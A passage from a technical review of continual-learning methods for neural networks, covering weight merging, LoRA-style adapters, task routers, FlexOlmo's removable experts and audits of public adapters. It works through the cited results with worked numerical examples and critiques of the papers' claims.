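| FOSTER | 1 | 0.46 million | 50.84% |
| GRACE | 7 | 3.22 million | 58.09% |
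| DER | 26 | 11.96 million | 58.95% |

GRACE came within one percentage point of DER's accuracy with 73% fewer weights. All three methods also store 2,000 old images, so none of them relies on the network alone to retain earlier classes.

### Compression rewrites the old weights

Merging removes the protection that freezing gave the old weights. GRACE starts the merged backbone at w·(old weights) + (1 − w)·(new weights), where w depends on the balance of old and new classes and on how many images of each are available. With 50 old classes of 40 stored images each and ten new classes of 500 images each, w is between 0.83 and 0.93, so every weight starts as roughly nine parts old and one part new. GRACE then trains the merged backbone to imitate the two separate ones.

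Every old weight will probably have changed since the developer last tested the model. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that each such update "slightly degrades the existing knowledge base". GRACE therefore lowers its threshold after every merge to make it more likely that the next backbone stays separate. The degradation problem is worse in *Progress & Compress* because its storage column changes after every task.

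The damage from a merge depends heavily on how it is done. On ten groups of ten classes, the full GRACE procedure ended at 60.80% accuracy, slightly above the 60.47% from keeping every backbone. Accuracy fell to 38.41% without the weighted starting point and with training only to imitate the larger model's final scores. The 60.80% is again only an average, and individual answers can change even when the backbones are permanently frozen, because all backbones feed a shared classifier that keeps training.

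A developer can compress new additions without changing the weights stored for earlier tasks. *Compression-aware Continual Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2020) describes a growing network that stores each task's weights in a compact, low-rank form. On a sequence of five datasets, this shrank the network from 8.02 to 1.35 megabytes and lowered accuracy from 93.05% to 90.84%, with no measured forgetting. Unlike GRACE, the method needs a task label. If a developer compresses each addition before testing and freezing it, as PackNet does with pruning, the test applies to the weights that will stay in use. A developer who merges additions later has to retest the old abilities after every merge.

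## One adapter per update, and the problem of choosing among them

If each update has its own adapter, a developer can switch the updates off one at a time, which the shared blocks in Lok's model did not allow. Most adapters for language models follow the design in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then outputs

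W·x + B·A·x

A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. In a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, −1) and B = (2, 1), A reduces the input (3, 1) to 3 − 1 = 2, and B turns that 2 into (4, 2), which is added to the layer's output. B normally starts at zero, so adding an adapter is function-preserving growth.

### What each adapter costs

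For a matrix with m rows and n columns, an adapter has r·(m + n) parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 blocks of seven matrices each, or 224 in all. In one block, each unit of rank costs:

| Matrices | Size of each | Parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Attention: key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 10,240 |
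| MLP: three matrices | 14,336 × 4,096, or the reverse | 55,296 |
| Total | | 81,920 |

Over 32 blocks, this comes to 2.62 million parameters per unit of rank, or 41.9 million at rank 16. About 190 rank-16 adapters would have as many parameters as the base model. Storage grows in proportion to the number of updates, not quadratically as in a progressive network. If the system uses only one adapter at a time, the compute needed to run it hardly grows.

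*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each adapter to an r × r matrix R. It finds the r input directions to which W responds most strongly and the corresponding output directions, then freezes both sets. Training changes only R, which maps the input directions to the output directions. At rank 16, an adapter for all 224 matrices would have 224 · 16² = 57,344 parameters, about 730 times fewer than with LoRA. The frozen directions take up as much space as one ordinary adapter, but all updates share them.

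To get this saving, the adapters must all use the same 16 directions, whereas LoRA can choose its 16 for each update. In their experiments, Rahimi Azghan and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, with rank 32 for their own method and rank 8 for the LoRA methods. They report a 64-fold saving on Llama-3-8B, but their calculation treats the value matrices as square. With the matrices' actual sizes, the saving is 52-fold.

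### Perpendicular adapters and the return of the limit

A system that does not know which task an input belongs to can simply use all its adapters at once. Like the blocks that Lok inserted, a new adapter can then disturb old answers even though the old weights are frozen. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, try to limit this interference with a method called O-LoRA. In the notation above, their rule is

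Bᵢᵀ·Bₜ = 0 for every earlier update i

The columns of B are the directions in which an adapter can change the layer's output. The rule requires the new adapter's directions to be perpendicular to those of all earlier adapters.

Applied strictly, the rule brings back the limit of a fixed-size layer, because at rank 16, 256 adapters use up all 4,096 output directions. Llama's key and value matrices have only 1,024 outputs, so 64 adapters would use them up. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues describe the rule as applying to A, the side that reads the input. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) applies it to the output side, as do the equations of Wang, Chen and colleagues. For a square matrix, the maximum number of adapters is the same on either side.

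A lower rank postpones the limit, since at rank 2 the 4,096 directions would hold 2,048 adapters. On a short series of text-classification tasks, O-LoRA's average accuracy was 73.0% at rank 2 and 74.2% at rank 16.

In practice, O-LoRA has no fixed limit on the number of adapters, because it only discourages overlap between them by adding a penalty to the training error. A 257th adapter would overlap with earlier ones and might interfere with them. Wang, Chen and colleagues say that sequences of hundreds of tasks need further study.

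Even perpendicular adapters do not preserve old outputs. Suppose the old adapter adds (2, 0) to a layer's output and the new one adds (0, 3) on the same input. The changes are perpendicular, but the total is (2, 3) instead of (2, 0). Saha and colleagues' rule is stronger because it requires a new change to leave the layer's outputs on old inputs unchanged. O-LoRA relies instead on the hypothesis that an adapter's directions capture the weight changes that matter to its task, and that small changes in other directions therefore do little harm.

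The experiments support this only in part. After training on 15 text datasets, T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, averaged 69.6% with O-LoRA and 61.2% with frozen adapters that did not follow the rule. A method that received task labels reached 77.9%. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.5% on MMLU before a short series of updates. Afterwards it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA and 28.6% without the rule. Random guessing would score 25%. General knowledge declined in both cases, even though the base weights and all earlier adapters were frozen.

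### JumpLoRA's sparse changes

*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) separates updates by which weights they change instead of by direction. The product B·A normally changes every entry of W. JumpLoRA learns a threshold during training and sets every change below it to zero. It introduces the threshold gradually, because B starts at zero and an early cut-off would stop the adapter from learning. After each task, it merges the remaining changes into the base weights and discards the adapter. The model does not grow and needs no router, but a developer can no longer switch off a single update.

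They tested the threshold on plain LoRA updates and combined with ELLA, an earlier method that penalises changes to entries that previous updates changed strongly. The table gives results for T5-Large on 15 text datasets, averaged over three task orders.

| Method | Final accuracy | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA updates | 55.9% | −22.1 points |
| With JumpLoRA | 63.8% | −15.5 points |
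| ELLA | 71.6% | −4.8 points |
| ELLA with JumpLoRA | 72.7% | −4.5 points |

Sparsity helps when a method has no other protection against forgetting, but it adds little to ELLA. On the shorter benchmark, adding JumpLoRA to ELLA increased forgetting from 0.5 to 1.9 points.

Dragomir and colleagues attribute the gains to updates that change largely separate weights. In the model's middle layer, JumpLoRA on its own set 87.6% of the changes to zero. The overlap between two updates, meaning the number of entries that both change divided by the number that either changes, averaged 0.065. Two random selections of 12.4% of the entries would overlap by about 0.066, so sparsity alone could account for the low overlap. With ELLA, 94.9% of the changes were zero and the overlap was 0.012, about half of what chance would give at that sparsity.

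Strict separation would limit the number of updates here too. If each update changed 5.1% of a matrix's entries and no entry could be changed twice, the matrix would have room for 19 updates, or eight if each changed 12.4%.

### Two accuracies that multiply

With a task label, none of this sharing is necessary. The system loads the frozen base and the task's adapter, so it runs the same calculation the developer tested. Without a label, a router has to infer the task from the input. If it chooses the wrong adapter, the answer may be wrong even though the right adapter is intact. This error looks the same as forgetting in a test that checks only final answers.

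Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate the two sources of error. They study class-incremental learning, in which each task adds new classes and the system must later choose among all of them without a label. For an input x,

P(class | x) = P(class | task, x) · P(task | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task identification. Suppose one update taught the system to tell cats from dogs, and another taught it to tell cars from lorries. Shown a cat, the system might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 within the animal task, and give the animal task a probability of 0.7. The overall probability of "cat" is then 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63.

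Accuracies multiply in the same way. If a system identifies the right task half the time and then picks the right class 84% of the time, it is right 42% of the time overall. This is close to what Kim, Xiao and colleagues measured for HAT on CIFAR-100. They also replaced HAT's ordinary training with a method called CSI, which uses rotated copies of images to teach each task's classifier what does not belong to it. The last column below divides the accuracy without labels by the accuracy with them.

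| Method | Tasks | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy without labels | Implied task identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 10 | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| HAT | 20 | 85.0% | 25.6% | 30% |
| HAT with CSI | 10 | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |
| HAT with CSI | 20 | 94.3% | 54.6% | 58% |

The implied figures are probably a little high. Images whose task is easy to identify are likely to be easy to classify too, so accuracy within correctly identified tasks may exceed the overall average. Still, dividing the same 100 classes into 20 tasks instead of 10 clearly made the right task much harder to identify, although it made each task slightly easier.

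Kim, Xiao and colleagues prove that good task identification and good outlier detection imply each other. Each task has an outlier detector that scores whether an input belongs to that task. The proof converts these scores into task probabilities by dividing each score by their sum. Suppose the correct task's detector gives an input 0.95 and every other detector gives it 0.05. With two tasks, the correct task's probability is 0.95/1.00 = 95%. With ten tasks it is 0.95/1.40 = 68%, and with 100 it is only 16%. The probability falls because each new task adds to the sum, even though no detector has become worse. Choosing the most likely task would still work in this example, but one overconfident new detector could change the result.

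Another weakness of training detectors in isolation is that an early one is never trained on the later tasks it will have to reject. Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, store some old examples and train each new classifier to reject them, then retrain the earlier classifiers to reject the new data. HAT's masks protect the adapter underneath, but the old output layers change at every update. This improves task identification but gives up some of the exactness that isolation was meant to provide. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, also use stored examples, arguing that an ordinary outlier detector ignores the information the system already has about its other tasks.

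Some designs have no router. In *From task-aware to task-agnostic parameter isolation for incremental learning*, Vicente-Sola, Kirkland and colleagues (2025) run the sub-networks for all tasks at once and train them to interfere less.

The theory assumes that every input belongs to exactly one task. That suits photographs sorted into separate classes, but a request to translate a medical report could call for two adapters. Other inputs belong to no update. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore distinguishes inputs that are foreign to one task from inputs that are new to the whole system. A router that doesn't check for the second kind must assign even an unrelated request to some adapter, so the request never reaches the unmodified base model that the developer tested.

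### Three routers

Latent-LoRA uses a router for language models, *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and *MARS* (Yan, 2026) uses one for image and text classifiers. The results below come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the three systems.

| | Latent-LoRA | CLARE | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | A small square matrix for each adapted weight matrix | A small two-layer network | A "slot" that scales and shifts the features |
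| Stored for routing | Five cluster centres per task and one shared covariance matrix | One autoencoder per task and layer | One key per slot and a shared projection |
| Training of the router | None, but its statistics change at each update | Each autoencoder trains once, then freezes | Continues at every update |
| When it adds a module | At every task | When a layer's inputs look new, with at least one per task | When a test finds low routing confidence |
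| Accuracy | 49–50 on mixed language tasks, 80% on classification | 75–89% | 42–57% on images, 80% on reviews |
| Forgetting | 0.01 points on mixed tasks, 0.6–0.7 on classification | 0.3–1.9 points | Included in average accuracy |
| Growth | 147,000 parameters per task on T5-Large, or 0.02% | About 2% per task | From 32 slots to between 44 and 65 |

### Latent-LoRA: routing by vocabulary

Latent-LoRA routes an input before the model's first block processes it. The frozen embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the router averages these vectors. For each task, the router stores five typical averages, found by clustering the training examples. It compares the new input's average with the stored ones to calculate a probability for each task, then blends the adapters in proportion to those probabilities.

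The router accounts for most of the method's success. On one order of 15 mixed language tasks, adding the small adapters together gave a score of 33.3 with 12.9 points of forgetting, while using the router raised the score to 48.6 and cut forgetting to 0.01. The method also penalizes overlap between adapters, but their small size leaves little room to separate them. At rank 32, the penalty could reach zero only if the ranks of all the adapters added up to 32 or less, which would leave about two directions for each of the 15 tasks.

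Rahimi Azghan and colleagues argue that later training cannot corrupt the router, because it has no trained parameters. That is true of the stored centres, but the router's decisions on old inputs can still change, because each new task takes a share of the probability. If two tasks fit an input with likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02, the better match gets 80% of the weight. If a third task is then added with a likelihood of 0.10, that share falls to 40%.

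The covariance matrix, which sets how much a difference in each direction counts, also changes with every update. This can change which centre is closest to an input, even when the input and the centres stay the same. Suppose an input differs from one centre by (2, 0) and from another by (0, 3). If both directions have a variance of 1, the squared distances are 4 and 9, so the first centre is closer. If new data raise the variance in the second direction to 4, the squared distances become 4 and 9/4 = 2.25, so the second centre is closer.

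The near-perfect routing on mixed tasks may also be partly due to the benchmark. In O-LoRA's tests, each input included a definition of the task and a list of permitted answers. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues also train on instructions, so the wording may work almost like a task label. Ordinary users would not supply such consistent wording. Averaging also discards word order, so the router cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that the router may confuse tasks with similar text, such as two kinds of review.

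Routing needs little storage for each task, but the covariance matrix that the tasks share is large. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, a task's five centres take 20,480 numbers, about a third as many as one of the paper's adapters for Llama-3-8B. The covariance matrix takes 16.8 million, the same as 256 of those adapters.

### CLARE: routing by reconstruction error

CLARE's router consists of autoencoders, small networks trained to compress an input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on one task usually reconstructs similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. In each layer that can grow, CLARE uses the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error.

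When a new task arrives, CLARE measures how many standard deviations each old autoencoder's error on the new data is above its usual error at a given layer. If every difference exceeds a threshold, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise it reuses an old one. The layer gets a new autoencoder either way. Without one, CLARE might route the task's inputs to an adapter added later, which would change what the deeper layers receive.

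In a test with ten tasks, raising the threshold from 0 to 20 reduced the number of adapters from 60 to 16, with only a slight loss in performance. The minimum was 15, because the first task adds an adapter to each of the six layers and each of the nine later tasks must add at least one. At a threshold of 20, the novelty test therefore added only one adapter beyond the minimum. Römer and colleagues required at least one new adapter per task because they found that every task needed some new parameters.

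On three sets of ten simulated tasks, CLARE's success rate, averaged over the whole sequence, was between 75.1% and 89.3%. Replay reached 60.5% to 77.6% and lost 21 to 25 points to forgetting. PackNet reached 4.8% to 10.5%. CLARE also learned and retained a sequence of 40 tasks. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it averaged 63.3%, compared with 51.1% for replay, but these figures are less certain because each task had only ten trials.

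Routing can also require many parameters. On the real robot, the autoencoders used to choose a skill had 6.08 million parameters in the layers that take in observations, 16 times as many as the 0.38 million in the adapters that store the skills.

Two features of the design could cause routing errors in longer sequences. Römer and colleagues adjust for the autoencoders' different error levels when deciding whether to grow, but the router compares the raw errors. If an autoencoder reconstructs everything fairly well, the router could send it inputs from other tasks. Each layer also selects its adapter separately. With ten adapters in each of six layers, a million combinations are possible, and training covers only a few of them. Even if a developer tests every task, an unusual input might produce an untested combination.

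### MARS: a router that keeps learning

MARS adds slots on top of a frozen encoder, a network that turns an image or text into features. A trained projection converts the features into a query, and the router compares this with each slot's key and blends the slots according to how well they match. Each update changes the projection, the keys and all the slots, then the classifier that gives the final answer, so nothing after the encoder stays frozen.

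To limit forgetting, MARS stores an anchor for each slot, which is the average of the features that slot has handled. It trains the classifier with a penalty on changes in its outputs for these anchors. Yan proves that the outputs for old inputs change little if the outputs for the anchors change little and every old input lies close to an anchor. Yan's measurements also show that the anchors move. Between consecutive tasks, their similarity to their earlier positions ranged from 0.65 (a turn of about 49 degrees) to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

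MARS has a more formal rule than CLARE for adding slots. For each input, it records the highest probability that any slot receives. It counts how many of the last 20 inputs reach a reference level based on recent values, then calculates a cautious lower estimate of the true proportion. If that estimate falls below a threshold, MARS adds a slot. For example, if 18 of the 20 inputs reach the level, the observed proportion is 90% but the lower estimate is 74%.

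Yan proves that this test adds an unnecessary slot at most 5% of the time if the inputs are independent and the true proportion is stable and above the threshold. But 1,000 tests could still add 50 unnecessary slots, so the guarantee does not rule out steady growth. The reference level also follows recent inputs, so if confidence declines slowly, the level declines with it, and the test may not detect that the old slots no longer fit.

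MARS grew modestly, ending with about 44 slots on CIFAR-100, 49 on a set of 200 image classes, 58 on 19 sets of product reviews and 65 on a larger image set. On the 200 classes, it averaged 49.5% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative with a frozen encoder. Without new slots, accuracy fell to about 41%. These averages do not distinguish forgetting from poor learning of new tasks.

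### Checking old routes

Frozen adapters make routing errors fairly easy to detect. A developer can record which adapters CLARE selects on a set of old test inputs, then repeat the test after an update. If the selections for an input are the same at every layer, the calculation is unchanged and the old result still holds. Latent-LoRA's proportions shift slightly with each new task, so the comparison can show only that an old answer has probably changed little. For MARS, matching routes are much weaker evidence that an answer is unchanged, because the slots and the classifier may have changed too.

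## FlexOlmo: adding and removing experts trained separately

In the adapter systems above, a single developer trains every module. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose modules are much larger and can come from organisations that never share data with one another. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and four US universities, designed it for owners such as hospitals and banks, which may be unable to release their data and may later want to withdraw it. Each owner trains a module on its own computers and hands over only the weights. Whoever runs the model can leave that module out, which Shi and colleagues claim removes the owner's data completely.

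### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer block, every token passes through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that MLP with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE, the model studied in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026), has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Such a model can hold many more weights than it uses for any one token.

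The router has one row of weights, rᵢ, for each expert. It scores an expert by multiplying that row with the token's list of numbers, x, entry by entry and adding the products. It then keeps the k highest-scoring experts and gives each a share gᵢ in proportion to e^score, so that the shares add up to 1. The layer outputs

y = Σ gᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts. Adapter routers make a similar choice, though some make it only once for a whole input.

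Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. Knowledge from any one dataset then spreads across many experts and the layers they share, so deleting one expert does not remove that knowledge.

### Training beside a frozen anchor

FlexOlmo starts from a public model, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights that Shi and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then takes four steps:

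1. Copy the public model's MLP in every block, which gives two identical experts per layer.
2. Freeze the original MLP, the attention layers and everything else that comes from the public model.
3. Train the copy on the private data, together with a router row for it, while the frozen expert works beside it.
4. Hand over the trained copy and its router row.

The two experts give the same output at first, so any shares that add up to 1 leave the model unchanged. The first step is therefore function-preserving growth. The frozen expert then acts as an anchor that keeps the modules compatible, because owners who have no contact with one another all train their modules to work alongside it. In a test with four experts, the average score was 38.8 without the anchor and at least 43.5 in every version with it.

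An existing language model converts 1,000 of the data owner's documents into lists of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the starting value of the owner's router row. During training, this row competes for each token with the public model's row, which stays frozen. The developer can then assemble the full model without further training by placing the experts side by side and stacking their rows into one router.

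### A routing example

Suppose x has only two entries and the layer uses two experts per token. The public row is (1, 1), a maths expert's row is (1.6, 0.5) and a news expert's row is (0.5, 1.7). A token from a maths problem has x = (3, 1), and a token from a recipe has x = (2, 2).

| | Public | Maths | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths token | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Recipe token | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Maths token, with a bias of −0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
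| Recipe token, with a bias of −0.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The recipe token shows the weakness of training in pairs. The maths row was trained only to distinguish maths from public text, and the news row only to distinguish news from public text. Each scores slightly higher than the public row on a recipe, so the two specialists displace the public expert, which is probably the best of the three for this token.

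Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias to each specialist's score, so that a specialist has to score higher than the public model by a margin. With a bias of −0.5, the recipe token goes to the public expert (52%) and the news expert (48%). The maths token still goes mainly to the maths expert (69%), with the rest going to the public expert (31%). If the maths expert outputs 10 and the public expert outputs 5, the layer outputs 0.69·10 + 0.31·5 = 8.45.

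Adding the same bias to every specialist cannot correct how they rank against each other, so news still outranks maths on the recipe token. In the four-expert test, the bias raised the average only from 45.8 to 46.7, and this gain is uncertain because each subtask had 100 questions.

### Size and results

The full system combines the public model with seven experts, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. These datasets stand in for closed ones, and each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The system has eight experts, counting the public model as one, and uses four at a time. It has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active. The four idle experts hold the other 17 billion, a little over 4 billion each. Another expert would add that many weights to store but would hardly change the computation per token, as long as only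 four were active. That computation is already nearly three times the public model's.

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo on 31 tasks. The table compares it with the public model, an ordinary model trained on the news expert's data, and Branch-Train-Merge, the best of the earlier merging methods they tried. Branch-Train-Merge runs separate models and averages their predictions. The last column gives results after an optional round of router tuning. A language model graded the news and poetry tasks.

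| Test | Public model | News-trained model | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo, untuned | FlexOlmo, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.9 | 36.4 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 26.9 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Average of all test groups | 42.4 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

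Ordinary training on one subject can destroy much of a model's general ability, as it did in the news-trained model. FlexOlmo gained the specialist skills without that loss, and its average score was 10.1% higher than Branch-Train-Merge's.

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, the paper's best-known figure, but do not show a calculation that gives it. The average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, which is a gain of 24%. About half of that rise comes from maths and code, which the public model could barely do. Across the other nine groups, the average rises from 50.8 to 56.7, or 12%. The MMLU score may also be slightly inflated, because Shi and colleagues chose the Reddit communities by searching with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions.

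Keeping the data separate moderately lowers performance. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 with twice the training computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, joint training scored 46.3. Using more experts per token improved MMLU scores up to four experts, after which the scores levelled off.

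### What disappears with an expert

To test removal, Shi and colleagues took out the news expert. Performance dropped on news writing but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The public model, which has no news expert, scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full system, so most of the ability to write news does not depend on that expert. Removal was selective, but this experiment cannot establish that every trace of the data is gone.

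The argument that removal is complete rests instead on how the model is built. The public model never trained on the owner's data. Each of the other owners trained an expert alongside the public model alone, with the shared layers frozen. The owner's data could therefore influence only that owner's expert, its router row and its bias. Deleting these leaves exactly the model that the others would have assembled if that owner had never taken part. This meets the aim of machine unlearning, which *GRIP* (2026) describes as producing a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data to be forgotten. Most unlearning methods only approximate that result, by training the model further.

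Exact removal still changes the model's behaviour. If the maths expert in the example is removed, the maths token goes to the public expert (79%) and the news expert (21%), a combination the model did not use for that token before. Results from earlier tests of the full model may therefore not apply to the reduced one.

Removing an expert is no longer exact if the developer has tuned the router. Before tuning, each owner trains a classifier to distinguish its private documents from public ones, then uses it to pick public documents that resemble the private data. The developer tunes all the router rows together on these selections and other public text. Each row therefore adjusts to the other experts' behaviour and to the documents their owners' classifiers picked. Deleting an expert and its row doesn't reverse these adjustments in the remaining rows.

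The trace is probably small. The router has only about a million weights (8 rows of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers) and was trained on public text, so it is unlikely to contain private passages. But an owner with a contractual right to complete removal could reasonably object. The developer could save the untuned rows and repeat the tuning without that owner. The tuning took 5 billion tokens in the original experiment, and skipping it would lower the average score by about one point.

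Overlapping data is a more serious limit, because the guarantee covers an owner's contribution rather than the content of its documents. Shi and colleagues made the news set by moving articles that a classifier recognised out of a public web crawl. Any article the classifier missed stayed in the public data, and a copy or long quotation on another site might have stayed too. In one version of the paper, they describe the closed datasets as designed to be disjoint from one another and from the public data. In the NeurIPS version, they describe them only as disjoint from one another. If the public model or a second expert was trained on the same document, that document would still influence the combined model after its owner's expert was removed.

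Removing an expert also does not affect anything made with it while it was in use. If someone trained another model or a new expert on FlexOlmo's answers, information from the withdrawn dataset could survive there, as it would in any downloaded copy of the removed expert.

### Extracting the private data

An owner who shares weights might still reveal some of the text used to train them. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths data and had a model generate ten 256-token continuations from the first 32 tokens of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. As a check, they ran the same attack on a model trained to memorise a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents.

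The rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the maths data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths expert. The public model reached 0.1% without training on that data, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. So of the about 70 documents in 10,000 that FlexOlmo leaked, perhaps ten could have been guessed anyway. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

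The FlexOlmo paper argues that these rates are a likely upper bound because maths was the smallest closed dataset and its expert went through it about three times. But the paper lists 20.3 billion tokens for maths and 9.9 billion for Reddit, so the Reddit expert would have gone through its data about five times. The Reddit expert's training text consisted of exam questions that another language model had written from the posts, which may make the original posts harder to recover. The test measured leakage only with the maths expert present, so it neither supports nor weakens the removal claim.

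### From domain experts to expandable models

Removable experts predate FlexOlmo. *DEMix Layers* (2021) introduced experts for particular subject areas that a developer could mix, add or remove, provided the training text was labeled by source. *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (2023) used experts for continual learning. Its method, Lifelong-MoE, adds experts and router rows when a new body of text arrives, and uses training penalties to preserve earlier knowledge. It always runs two experts per token, so the computation per token does not increase as the model grows. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) combined separately trained models into one mixture but then needed joint training on everyone's data. FlexOlmo's contribution was to eliminate this joint training.

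Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, eliminate it in another way. Their system, DUME, calculates the router directly with the formula

W = (A + λI)⁻¹ · b

Here A is a running total of how the entries of the token lists vary together, b is a running total of the lists for each subject, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The developer adds a subject by adding its figures to both totals, and removes it by subtracting them.

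Unlike FlexOlmo, DUME accepts experts whose attention layers have changed, and averages those layers. The developer can later subtract an expert from the average. If three experts have the values 2, 4 and 9 for some weight, the average is 5, and removing the 9 gives (3·5 − 9)/2 = 3, the average of the other two. Fanì and Ersoy conclude that DUME can forget an expert perfectly. Unless all the experts share the same frozen attention layers, this also requires recomputing the running totals for the remaining subjects, because those totals came from signals that had passed through the old average.

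With four specialists based on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, DUME retained 96.8% of their performance on average, compared with 76.9% for Branch-Train-MiX. With 9-billion-weight Gemma models it reached 104.0%, but that average includes 130% for maths, where the specialist was overfitted and weak. The other three subjects averaged 95%.

Freezing the shared layers does not always work. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on FlexOlmo, added separately trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished chat model with 7 billion weights. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 on tool use when the layers that handle input and output tokens could change, but only 20.3 when they were frozen, barely above the 19.6 scored before training. The paper's method, BAR, therefore lets shared layers change in the later stages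 of training and averages the changed layers across experts. Deleting an expert from the finished model would leave its contribution to that average behind. Removing it exactly would require recomputing the average and retraining the router.

BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for repeating only the final stages of training on all the data and 50.5 for repeating an earlier stage too. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other category by less than two points. But the chat score was 48.9 for the original model and 38.7 for the five-expert model, so Morrison and colleagues' statement that existing abilities do not degrade is too strong. Using fewer experts per token also worked less well than in FlexOlmo. The overall score fell to 48.2 with four of the five experts and to 36.8 with three.

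Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. The drawback of using a removable expert to refuse harmful requests is that anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try the reverse by moving dangerous knowledge into experts that the developer removes before release. Their method, REX, starts from a mixture-of-experts model that has already learned this knowledge. In each layer, it copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. Of the experts, further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while training on general text changes only the originals.

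Deleting the new experts from the model Intern-S2 removed much less knowledge than FlexOlmo's construction would. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the deletion lowered the model's score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge. But without them, the model still kept almost three quarters of its margin above guessing. Jin and colleagues lowered the score to 29.6% only after a second step that disrupts the remaining experts' internal signals for hazardous text.

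Jin and colleagues also report that removal with REX survives ordinary finetuning better than removal with other methods. After finetuning on 250 million tokens of general instruction data, another model, Qwen3.5, scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio with REX and 78.3% with the competing method that had been best before finetuning. On Intern-S2, however, the REX score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. They also finetuned the REX models with the removable experts still attached, so that those experts could absorb much of the relearned material, and then deleted them. Someone who downloads and finetunes the public version can't do this, because it doesn't include those experts.

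## Auditing adapters before they are combined

FlexOlmo's experts fit together because every owner trains their expert alongside the same frozen model. Public adapters are not guaranteed to fit together. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, count hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models. Their makers used different data and settings, and sometimes different versions of the base model. A user can still download several and merge them into one base model.

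*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) treats each merged adapter as an update and measures how much of the base model's ability survives. This ICML workshop paper mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the public adapters considered for the study would have distorted its results, so the paper proposes two checks to run before any merge.

### Two checks on each adapter

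The first check compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model that will receive the adapter. The names must match exactly. One of six candidates was listed on the Hub as a Llama 3.1 adapter, but its configuration file named Llama 3. The two models have the same architecture, so the adapter loads without an error, but its weight changes were learned from different starting weights. If training moves a weight from 2 to 5, the adapter stores +3. Adding 3 to the same weight in a model where it starts at 4 gives 7 instead of 5.

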